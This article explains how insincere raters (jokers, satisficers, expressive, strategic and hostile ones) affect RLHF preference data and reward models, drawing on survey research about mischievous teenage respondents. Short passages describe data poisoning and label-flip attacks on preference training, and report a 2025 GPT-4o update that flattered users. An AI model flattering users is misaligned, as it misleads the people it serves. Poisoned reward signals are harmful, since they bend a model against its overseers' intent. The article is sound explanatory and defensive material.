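# Mischievous, ironic and insincere respondents in human feedback data

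## Human feedback and the kinds of insincere answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. People compare or rate the answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments so that it can score answers nobody has rated. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers call the judgments human feedback data, and developers also use them to test finished models and to rank models from different companies.

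Learning from human feedback assumes that people mean what they click. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides this assumption into three parts: each rater has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the data, whether a contractor, a volunteer or a user who tapped a thumbs-up.

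Some raters are joking, being sarcastic, or clicking through just to get paid. A few may want to do damage. Survey researchers dealt with such respondents long before anyone trained a chatbot, and most of the terms for them come from that field.

### Who supplies the judgments

The main form of human feedback is the preference comparison, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

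Paid workers make most of these comparisons. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of those 50 relied on crowdworkers from marketplaces and vendors such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. In the commercial process Lambert describes, the developer and a data vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, and the developer expects to discard much of the early batches. Developers now also use AI models to produce some of their preference data, though the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive asset.

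Raters often mark which response they prefer and how strongly they prefer it. One common scale has eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength ratings before training the reward model and keep only which response was preferred.

Comparisons are hard to check because two honest people can prefer different answers. Labeling a photograph of a cat as a dog is a mistake, but a comparison typically has no true label to check a rater against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and paying such workers, adds that the quality of the finished model is also a poor guide, because it is known late, is noisy, and reflects everyone's work at once.

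Volunteers also provide feedback. On Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank models on a public leaderboard, and the company says they have changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

Ordinary users also give feedback by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and these ratings can be used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs, which, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Nobody has suggested that those users were insincere, but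 the episode shows that casual clicks can help change the behavior of a model used by millions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its training sources in its *Model training notice*, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* explains that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stores the whole related conversation.

Some people become raters without knowing it. Kirk and colleagues found projects that treated votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow as judgments of quality, though Reddit users may well upvote a post because it is a good joke.

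Red-teaming differs from all of these because insincerity is part of the job. A red-teamer writes prompts under false pretences to make a model misbehave and so find its faults. Companies also pay for this work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists "adversarial testing" beside preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of its outside workers.

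### From clicks to a reward model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It starts from the idea that each item in a contest has a hidden strength, a positive number *p*, and that A beats B with probability *p*A / (*p*A + *p*B). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, the same formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

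Lambert gives two example replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The warm reply acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and recommends rest. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Suppose a reward model scores the warm reply 2 and the blunt reply 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose the warm reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

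The model is fitted by adjusting its scores until its predictions match the clicks as closely as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a click on the warm reply and 1.31 for a click on the blunt reply. To lower the average penalty, the program widens the gap between the two scores after a click on the warm reply and narrows it after a click on the blunt reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is a basic statistical method, and here a very large neural network produces the scores.

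The formula has no term for why a rater chose a reply. It allows for disagreement by predicting that 27 raters in 100 will prefer the blunt reply, so a joker's click on that reply is counted among the 27 and looks like the rest.

Who gives the feedback also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference". The scores depend on which people the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure weighs them, so a group that answers more often counts for more.

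### Satisficing and payment-seeking

Satisficing means settling for an answer that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for decisions in general, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), Krosnick wrote that answering a question well takes four steps. The respondent has to work out what the question means, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgment, and turn the judgment into one of the answers offered.

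In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly, and may take the first option that seems reasonable or agree with any statement in the question. In strong satisficing, the respondent glances at the question, skips the search and the judgment, and gives an answer that will seem acceptable. The respondent might give every item the same rating, say "don't know", or pick at random. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the task is hard, when the respondent is less able to do it, and when motivation is low.

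Comparing two long chatbot answers is hard, and few people are still motivated by the two-hundredth pair. A weakly satisficing rater skims both replies and picks the first that seems acceptable. A strongly satisficing rater picks the one on the left, or the longer one. Satisficing belongs in the classification because these choices do not reflect considered judgment, although neither rater is exactly lying. It differs from a non-attitude, which is the answer of someone who has no opinion and would not have found one with more effort.

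Payment-seeking raters answer for the fee. They overlap heavily with satisficers, since putting in little thought is the quickest way to earn, but payment-seeking describes a rater's motive, whereas satisficing describes how much thought they put in. Some payment-seekers work quite hard, lying about their qualifications to get into a well-paid task, or watching for attention checks (questions meant only to catch people who aren't reading) and answering those carefully.

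It would be unfair to blame every careless answer on the individual rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change what raters reward, and that shared conditions may push many raters in the same direction. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, a thousand raters on the same platform provide less information than a thousand independent raters would, even if none of them cheats.

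### Mischief and irony

Mischievous respondents give false, often extreme answers for fun. The term comes from research on teenagers' questionnaires, where some respondents claim improbable things about themselves. A mischievous rater of chatbot answers might reward the funniest or most appalling one.

An ironic rating looks similar to a joke, but the ironic rater states the opposite of what they think and expects the reader to notice. Someone who gets a useless reply, presses thumbs-up and types "brilliant, thanks a lot" has made their judgment clear to anyone who reads the comment, but the button records approval. In principle, a reader who catches the tone can correct the label. A joker's rating may contain no judgment to recover, because the joker wasn't considering whether the reply was good.

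### Expressive answers, and how common they are

Expressive responding means stating a belief one does not hold in order to show support or hostility. A Republican who privately thinks the economy is doing well under a Democratic president may tell a pollster that it is doing badly, as a way of criticizing the president.

After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans a photograph of the crowd that day and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration, and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans chose the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans probably knew their answer was wrong.

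Researchers dispute how far this generalises. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, ran several experiments designed to discourage expressive answers about political rumours, including the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that most people who endorse such rumours are not pretending. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used many methods to test whether people who said fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. They urged respondents to be honest, gave them other ways to vent, and let them bet money on predictions that followed from the claim. They also ran a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody has to admit agreeing with any particular one. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it.

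Erik Nisbet's team invented political falsehoods, then asked people in repeated surveys around the 2020 election whether they had heard and believed them. Northwestern University's *New study on election misinformation by CCPP director Erik Nisbet* reports that few people claimed to have seen or believed the politically convenient falsehoods, though partisan bias grew as Election Day approached and fell afterwards.

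Treatments meant to draw out more honest answers fairly consistently narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' stated beliefs. Across 44 American studies, they reduce the average gap from about 19% of the scale to about 14%, or by roughly a quarter. Paying people for correct answers reduces it by about a third.

It is hard to tell what that quarter consists of. The respondents may have been lying until the money gave them a reason to stop. Or they may have reasoned lazily towards the conclusion they liked until the money made them think again, in which case the original answer was biased but sincere. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of the field, holds that partisan gaps often do not reflect sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their cause is difficult to determine. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) goes further and finds the evidence for insincerity in particular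 limited and ambiguous. On balance, deliberate misreporting appears real but modest, with occasional spikes when people use their answer to a question to show loyalty.

In these studies, Americans answered factual questions about politics, so the results don't show how often people judging chatbots answer insincerely. They do suggest looking for insincere ratings on prompts about politics, companies that people love or hate, and anything else a rater might want to praise or condemn.

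### Strategic and hostile answers

A strategic rater has a real preference and misstates it to get a better result. Suppose ten people rate a reply from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the average. Nine give it 70. The tenth thinks it deserves 40 but enters 0, and the average falls from 67 to 63. If the developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, exaggerating has no effect. The strategic rater then has to vote against their own judgment on some pairs to shift the model's general habits.

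*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two published methods for learning from raters with diverse preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, change the outcome from nearly the best possible to nearly worthless. This result is not evidence that raters behave this way, and most would need to know far more about the training process than they do to manipulate it this way.

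Hostile raters give false answers to make the model worse, or to make it misbehave in a way that suits them. Machine-learning researchers call this data poisoning, which means planting false training data to change how a model behaves. A competent attacker has good reason to answer honestly on everything except what they are targeting.

### One comparison, seven raters

In the example of the panicking speaker, the screen shows the blunt reply on the left and the warm one on the right. Seven raters each click on the blunt reply, though each would have called the warm one better if asked seriously and given a minute to think.

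| Rater | Why the click goes to the blunt reply | What the rater's other answers may look like |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | It is on the left and looks fine at a glance | A lean towards one side of the screen, little time spent on long replies |
| Payment-seeking | It is on the left, and the next task pays the same | High volume, very even timing, sudden care on anything resembling a check |
| Mischievous | A chatbot telling a panicking person to stop overthinking is funny | Extreme ratings, absurd answers to unrelated questions |
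| Ironic | The rater finds it dreadful and "praises" it | Sarcastic comments beside top marks, otherwise a sensible record |
| Expressive | The rater is sick of gushing chatbots and wants the company to know | Ordinary on neutral prompts, one-sided on sore subjects |
| Strategic | The rater wants terser models everywhere and votes terse even here | A steady push in one direction |
| Hostile | The rater wants a model that is cold to people in distress | Possibly nothing unusual outside the target |

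A bare preference dataset contains only the prompt, the two replies and which reply the rater chose. The seven raters' entries are therefore identical, and they also match the entry of an eighth rater who has stage fright, finds briskness calming and sincerely prefers the blunt reply.

The right-hand column helps only if the developer has kept timings, comments and a stable identity for each rater, and even then it helps more in some cases than in others. Shuffling which reply appears on the left will identify raters who always click left, but it won't show whether they were tired or only wanted the money. A joker and a saboteur may both choose bad answers repeatedly. An expressive rater who keeps voting against gushing replies produces much the same record as someone who sincerely dislikes them.

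Motive still matters, because it affects whether the clicks cancel out. If the developer shuffles the replies, people who always click left will favour the warm one about as often as the blunt one. Expressive raters with the same grievance all skew the results in the same direction, and a hostile rater chooses which way to skew them.

There are four main views of the problem. Some people hold that insincere answers are noise, and that a large enough dataset averages them out. Others cite those surveys of teenagers to argue that a few jokers can badly distort the answers about anything rare, however large the sample. A more security-minded group would treat insincere feedback as an attack and plan for a rater who deliberately chooses what to distort. The last group thinks that most odd answers come from dissenters or people with no opinion, and that calling them insincere is usually a mistake.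 The groups disagree about how many insincere answers get into the data and how they get there, whether those answers cancel out once developers fit a reward model, and whether any check can catch insincere raters without excluding honest dissenters.

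## First view: insincere answers are noise that averages out

Most people who build reward models don't try to find out which raters were joking. They expect the honest answers to outweigh the false ones, and the arithmetic behind this is sound.

The assumption goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought human feedback into modern deep learning. The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair and judged hundreds or thousands of pairs. When fitting the reward model, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, because they expected people to make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

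The 10% allowance limits the damage from a single absurd click. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points above another and the rater picks the worse one. The plain Bradley–Terry formula gives a penalty of about 10, which grows as the gap widens. With the allowance, the model never gives either clip less than a 5% chance of being picked, so the penalty for one click cannot exceed 3.

On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as labels computed from the true game score, or slightly worse, and often did only as well as 40% fewer computed labels. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), put the rate of human mistakes at 5% to 10%. These mistakes did little harm in most games but serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

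### Why random answers do limited harm

Suppose a share *p* of sincere raters would choose reply A over reply B, and a share *e* of all answers is random. The random answers split evenly, so the share of clicks that A receives is

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2

Subtracting one half leaves (1 − *e*)(*p* − 1/2). Unless every answer is random, this has the same sign as *p* − 1/2, so the reply that sincere raters prefer still wins.

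With *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, A gets 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74 of the clicks. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Larger gaps shrink by more. A gap of 4, where 98% of sincere raters agree, falls to about 2.05, because no reply can win more than 90% of the clicks when a fifth of them are random. The model still ranks the replies correctly, but the reward gaps for clear and overwhelming wins are closer together.

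A random answer agrees with the sincere one half the time, so 20% random answers amount to 10% label flips. *ROPO* (2024) proves the matching result for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A flip rate *η* moves the learned preference from *p* to *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*η*, which is 0.74 again in this example. *ROPO* treats the shift as a defect because the learned probability is wrong. Someone who holds the first view would answer that the preferred response still wins. In both results, that is true only while the flip rate stays below one half, a limit that deliberate reversal can exceed but random clicking cannot.

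Majority voting removes much of the remaining error when several people judge the same pair. A single rater from this pool picks the reply that most sincere people prefer 74% of the time. The majority of five independent raters picks it 89% of the time, and the majority of eleven picks it 96% of the time. When each pair gets only one rater, training a reward model has a similar effect because the same network is fitted to many comparable pairs.

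Averaging out the noise takes more data. In the example, the preference's distance from one half fell from 0.30 to 0.24, a factor of 1.25. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of answers, so the developer needs about 1.25², or 1.56, times as many answers to measure the preference equally well. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a complete training method, as 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² for a flip rate *ε*. The factor is 1.56 when 10% of answers are flipped and 25 when 40% are.

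### The argument from scale

Developers can often afford more data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that a reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with noisy labels. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to a prompt, and the large model scored the choice. The best achievable improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers then redrew the labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The same trend appeared, with a slightly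 looser fit. They suspect that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out.

Because the improvement grows slowly with data, losing some data reduces it only slightly. If a fifth of the answers are random, 300,000 comparisons are about as informative as 192,000 clean ones. By the square-root-of-logarithm rule, that lowers the achievable improvement by perhaps 2% or 3%. This rough calculation combines two separate theories, but it is probably the best reason for a developer not to worry about jokers.

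It does assume a convenient kind of error, because the Bradley–Terry formula mostly changes labels on pairs where the two replies are about equally good and a mistake matters little. A joker is more likely to mislabel a pair in which one reply is obviously terrible.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) went further and used votes that nobody had vetted. It trained models on 15 million comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one, so each label was already the result of a vote. With more data, the models got better at spotting planted flaws, and the largest model also got better at recognizing correct answers. The models did not get better at predicting subjective preferences, possibly because some of those tests reward longer or more heavily formatted replies.

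The source of the votes also mattered. With 800,000 comparisons from each site, the StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Even 800,000 comparisons did not average out whatever else the Reddit and Quora voters were rewarding. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that people's subjectivity and inconsistency persist however much data a developer collects.

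### Losses that expect errors

A developer can also build the errors into the loss, the penalty formula that training tries to minimize. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for a known flip rate *ε*. For each comparison they calculate the ordinary penalty for the recorded label and the penalty for the opposite label, and combine them:

corrected penalty = [(1 − *ε*) × recorded − *ε* × opposite] / (1 − 2*ε*)

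For the panicking speaker, the ordinary penalties were 0.31 for a click on the warm reply and 1.31 for a click on the blunt one. With a flip rate of 10%, they become 0.19 and 1.44. If the sincere choice is the warm reply, nine clicks in ten are warm and one is blunt, so the average penalty is 0.31, the same as with no flips. Each joke label now counts for more, but the correction works because the honest labels also count for more, and there are more of them.

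To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to finish film reviews on a positive note, after flipping 40% of the preference labels. Ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The correction also raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94 when applied to a separate reward model.

The method needs a flip rate, and nobody knows the true rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing a value by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on data held out of training.

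### R3M: an error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the single rate. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own error term, *δ*, and predicts the recorded choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*chosen − *r*rejected + *δ*)))

A large *δ* can account for a strange click without any change to the scores. To keep the model from fitting every click this way, training adds a fixed penalty *λ* for each unit of *δ*, which makes most of the error terms exactly zero.

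Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and the model scores the warm reply 3 points above the blunt one. A click on the warm reply gets no error term, but a click on the blunt reply gets a *δ* of 3, which cancels the gap. In ordinary training, that click would pull on the scores with a strength of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. R3M reduces this to 0.5 because it caps the pull of every click at *λ*.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be about as accurate as with clean data, even if someone chose the errors on purpose, provided that the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This is a demanding condition. If 5% of raters are always joking, the guarantee never becomes tight. The theorem also sets the penalty on *δ* so high that every error term stays at zero, which reduces R3M to ordinary training. Read that way, the theorem supports the first view, because it means that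 a small number of bounded errors does little harm even without a special method.

The experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of error, each at three levels. Some simulated raters made mistakes mainly on close calls, some gave too much weight to the end of a clip, and some got the clearest comparisons wrong. A rater who finds it funny to choose the obviously terrible reply makes this last kind of error. R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations, though the results of individual runs often overlapped. When the clearest quarter of comparisons was flipped, robots trained with R3M earned only 16% to 26% of what they earned when trained on the true reward, and ordinary training did worse still.

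Bukharin and colleagues also tested R3M on real human preferences, using the language model Llama-2 7B, with another AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, as judge. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from about 60% with ordinary DPO to 64% on dialogue, and from 58% to 62% on summarization. Filtering out suspicious comparisons and training again did slightly better on summarization but took twice as much computation.

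R3M assigned a nonzero error term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarization comparisons. Claude's judgments matched these labels less often than the others, which suggests that many were mistakes, although sincere minority opinions would also lower the match rate.

Other estimates for the dialogue data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection are far higher. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites 25% to 30%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. The methods evidently count different things as noise, and a developer who has to supply a flip rate has little basis for choosing one.

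### What the view needs, and the reply

For the errors to cancel, they must not depend on who is answering, what the question is about, or what errors other raters make. Real raters can break each of these conditions. Randomizing the order of the replies does not correct a rater's habit of choosing the longer one. Errors concentrated on one topic can outnumber honest answers there while remaining rare overall. If five raters give the same answer as a shared joke, their majority vote is no more informative than one rater's answer.

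Im and Li prove that a model can keep its error near zero at almost any flip rate below one half, if the dataset is large and the model represents good and bad replies in clearly different ways. They expect the result to hold when the flip rate varies between comparisons, with the average rate replacing the single rate. They expect a weaker guarantee if someone can choose which labels to corrupt, because the theory then has to cover the worst possible arrangement of corrupted labels.

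People who hold the first view reply that a richer model of the noise can absorb what simple averaging misses. Much of the work since 2025 takes this approach:

- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a flip depends on the comparison.
- Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train several reward models and combine them case by case, so that conflicting raters don't all have to fit one average. On simulated robot tasks this predicted preferences more reliably than a single model.
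- *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) asks whether a label's influence fades to nothing as the label becomes more extreme. It finds that no earlier version of DPO has this property, and offers one that does. The 10% allowance of 2017 has it too.
- Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the *K* comparisons with the most influence on training, or give them less weight. For a simplified class of models, they prove limits on the damage from any *K* flips, including flips an attacker chose.

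The last two go well beyond random error, which weakens the objection that the first view can only handle honest mistakes. But Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers at most *K* flips, so the developer needs a sensible guess at *K*, and removing influential comparisons also discards some honest ones.

The usual way of testing such methods also favors the first view. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the labels on a fixed share of comparisons chosen uniformly at random, which it calls a standard protocol. This tests a method only on errors that are independent by design. The richer models are still partly unproven for errors that depend on the comparison itself, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes learning accurate rewards from data with such errors as an open problem.

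## Second view: a few jokers distort the answers about rare things

Averaging works when honest answers to a question outnumber false ones. People who hold the second view accept this for ordinary questions but say it fails for questions about rare things. If 1% of people have done something and another 1% falsely say they have as a joke, half the reported cases are false. Surveying ten times as many people does not change that proportion. Much of the evidence comes from American teenagers, a surprising number of whom have falsely told researchers that they are adopted, are blind or have an artificial limb.

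### False adoptees in Add Health

Most school surveys are anonymous, so nobody can check the answers. The National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health) was confidential rather than anonymous, so researchers could compare what a pupil wrote on the school questionnaire with what the same pupil, and a parent, later told an interviewer at home.

In 2000 a team working with these data reported that adopted teenagers smoked, drank, fought and skipped school more than others. When the team checked the home interviews, it found that 88 of the 458 teenagers who had called themselves adopted were not (Education Week, 2014). Those 88 had given extreme answers about their bad behavior. In *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents* (2002), Fan, Miller and colleagues concluded that their earlier article may have substantially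 overstated the differences.

*Effects of Validity Screening Items on Adolescent Survey Data* (Cornell, Klein and colleagues, 2011) summarizes other false claims that the interviews exposed. Of 863 pupils who said they were born outside the United States, 176 later admitted that they were born there, and a parent confirmed it. Another 253 said they had used an artificial limb for at least a year. Interviewers confirmed only two of these claims, 248 pupils took theirs back, and three did not answer. Very few teenagers have an artificial limb, and at least 98% of the claims to use one were false, compared with about a fifth of the claims to be adopted or foreign-born.

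Some of these pupils had probably just ticked the wrong box. In *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2006) tried to separate careless or confused pupils from "jokesters", who gave false answers on purpose. The jokesters distorted some results considerably more. The researchers thought this distortion would probably not seriously affect studies of large groups, but might seriously affect studies of adoptees, immigrants or disabled pupils.

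Without interviews, a false figure can last for years. In 1987, researchers asked 11,419 American pupils how often they had carried a handgun at school. About 2.6% of boys said they had, including 0.8% who said they did it nearly every day. Answers like these led to the claim that American pupils bring 135,000 guns to school every day, which a news magazine published and professional bodies repeated for over a decade. Cornell and colleagues suspect that some of the boys were being provocative or had marked the wrong answer, though nobody can now tell how many.

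In a later survey, another team looked at 414 pupils who claimed to have carried a weapon to school six or more times in the past month. Many also claimed frequent suicide attempts and heroin use, along with daily exercise and a diet high in carrots and milk. They seem to have picked the most extreme answer whatever the question.

### How 1% of pupils can change a group's results

Suppose a school district surveys 10,000 pupils, of whom 100 belong to some minority group. Ten of the 100 use a certain drug, so the true rate is 10%. Now suppose that 99 of the other 9,900 pupils, or 1%, claim as a joke that they belong to the group and use the drug. The group now appears to have 199 members, of whom 109, or 55%, use the drug.

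In general, let *g* be the group's true share of all pupils, *q* its true rate of drug use, and *j* the share of outsiders who make both false claims. Then

reported rate = [*gq* + (1 − *g*)*j*] / [*g* + (1 − *g*)*j*]

The number of pupils does not appear in the formula, so a larger survey only measures the wrong figure more precisely. The size of the group matters a great deal:

| True members among 10,000 pupils | Jokers (1% of everyone else) | True drug use in the group | Reported drug use in the group |
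|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 11% |

The jokers barely affect the figure for the whole district. If 10% of all pupils use the drug and none of the 99 jokers do, reported use across the district rises only from 10% to 11%. A plausible figure for the district is therefore almost no evidence that the figure for the group is accurate.

A large distortion requires the same people to give two false answers. If the 99 jokers lied about belonging to the group but answered the drug question honestly, and a tenth of them used the drug, the group's rate would still be about 10%. If they answered the drug question by tossing a coin, it would be about 30%. The jokers don't have to intend to make the group look bad. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, the education researcher whose work on this problem is best known, told Education Week that a pupil may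 find it funny to claim to be gay and, separately, funny to claim to be suicidal. Researchers then link the two answers in their analysis.

### Robinson-Cimpian's screening method

Robinson-Cimpian, who now publishes as Joseph Cimpian, coined the term "mischievous responder" in a 2011 paper with Dorothy Espelage. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys*, a reviewer had asked the pair how they could be sure that the teenagers who said they were gay really were. They had no interviews to check the answers against, so Robinson-Cimpian looked for other answers that a joker might enjoy giving. Of the pupils who said they were transgender, 41% also said they were unusually tall or short.

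A 2014 paper turned this into a general method. The researcher first chooses screener items, which are questions with a rare answer that a prankster might find amusing, such as being blind or having several children. The rare answer should have no real connection with the group or the outcome under study. The researcher then counts how many rare answers each pupil gave. If the items are well chosen, honest gay and straight pupils should have similar counts, so a large difference between the groups is a warning sign. The researcher then removes the pupils with the highest counts, re-estimates the difference in the outcome between the groups, and repeats this with lower cut-offs to see how much the estimate changes.

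Robinson-Cimpian applied the method to a 2012 web survey of more than 11,800 pupils at 22 Wisconsin high schools, using ten screener items. More than 95% of pupils gave fewer than two rare answers, and about 2% gave three or more. Among pupils who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ), 11.7% gave three or more, compared with 1.5% of those who said they were heterosexual. Among pupils with the most extreme answers, 80% claimed to be LGBQ and 75% claimed a physical disability.

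Removing pupils with three or more rare answers shrank the gaps between groups. In the full sample, more than 25% of transgender pupils said they frequently considered suicide, compared with 1.2% of their peers. After the removal, fewer than 1% of transgender pupils said so. The LGBQ–heterosexual gap in frequent suicidal thoughts shrank by more than two-thirds, and the gap between disabled and other pupils by more than 80%. Suspected jokers had also inflated the LGBQ–heterosexual gap in recent cocaine or crack use from 4 percentage points to 12, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

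Since earlier studies suggested that up to 12% of teenagers answer untruthfully, Robinson-Cimpian considered it reasonable to remove the top 2% or even 5%. Removing too few respondents is also a risk. Suppose screening in the district of 10,000 catches 80 of the 99 jokers and wrongly removes one real member of the group who does not use the drug. That leaves 99 real members, ten of whom use the drug, and 19 jokers. Reported use is still about 25%, two and a half times the true rate.

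### Later results, and the objection

Later evidence was more mixed. In 2018 Cimpian and five co-authors reported that accounting for suspected mischief reduced the average health gap between LGBQ and heterosexual youth by up to 46% for boys and 23% for girls. According to the abstract, reproduced by Medical Brief, gaps in drug and alcohol use shrank most, while gaps in bullying and suicidal thoughts did not change. Cimpian and Jennifer Timmer then repeated the analysis in a study whose design a journal had accepted before they analyzed any data, so they could not choose a method to suit the result. According to NYU Steinhardt's description of this work, *Mischievous Responders*, jokers may lead researchers to seriously overestimate drug and alcohol use among LGBQ youth, but they probably have virtually no effect on the estimated extra risk of bullying and suicidal thoughts.

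The finding about suicidal thoughts conflicts with the result from Wisconsin. Rarity may explain some of the difference, because the Wisconsin question concerned *frequent* thoughts of suicide, which only 1.2% of transgender pupils' peers reported. In a talk at the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, Cimpian said that rare outcomes, such as heroin use, are among the most vulnerable to bias, and that the choice of detection method also affects the estimates. Anyone who cites the 2014 figures on suicide as the size of the jokers' effect should mention that the later studies found no such effect.

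Phillips, Felt and colleagues raise the main published objection in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, warning that screening may erase real differences by mistaking minority teenagers for jokers. Two of them, Gregory Phillips and Michelle Birkett, had co-authored the 2018 study with Cimpian. That study's screener items covered asthma, eating carrots, height, pregnancy, carrying a gun to school and visits to the dentist. Earlier research had linked pregnancy, asthma and gun-carrying to being a sexual minority, so honest LGBQ pupils were more likely to give answers that counted as odd. Removing high scorers could therefore remove the LGBQ teenagers with the hardest lives and make the group look better off than it is.

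Phillips and colleagues also call the cut-offs arbitrary. In one of the studies they discuss, the gaps did not change significantly until 10% to 20% of the data had been removed, and a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. They add that nobody interviewed the pupils about why they answered as they did. Confusing questions, poor reading skills, fatigue or data entry errors could produce strange records. They prefer to call these pupils "inaccurate responders" and to use simple checks with one right answer, such as 2 + 2.

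Cimpian and Timmer reply partly that they use the method as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much a conclusion depends on a suspicious group of answers, and don't claim to identify individual liars. The results for bullying and suicidal thoughts also support them, because those gaps should have shrunk too if the screener were simply deleting LGBQ teenagers with hard lives. This argument is good but not decisive. Pregnancy and gun-carrying might be linked more closely to drug use than to being bullied, in which case the screener could remove real drug users and leave the other gaps unchanged.

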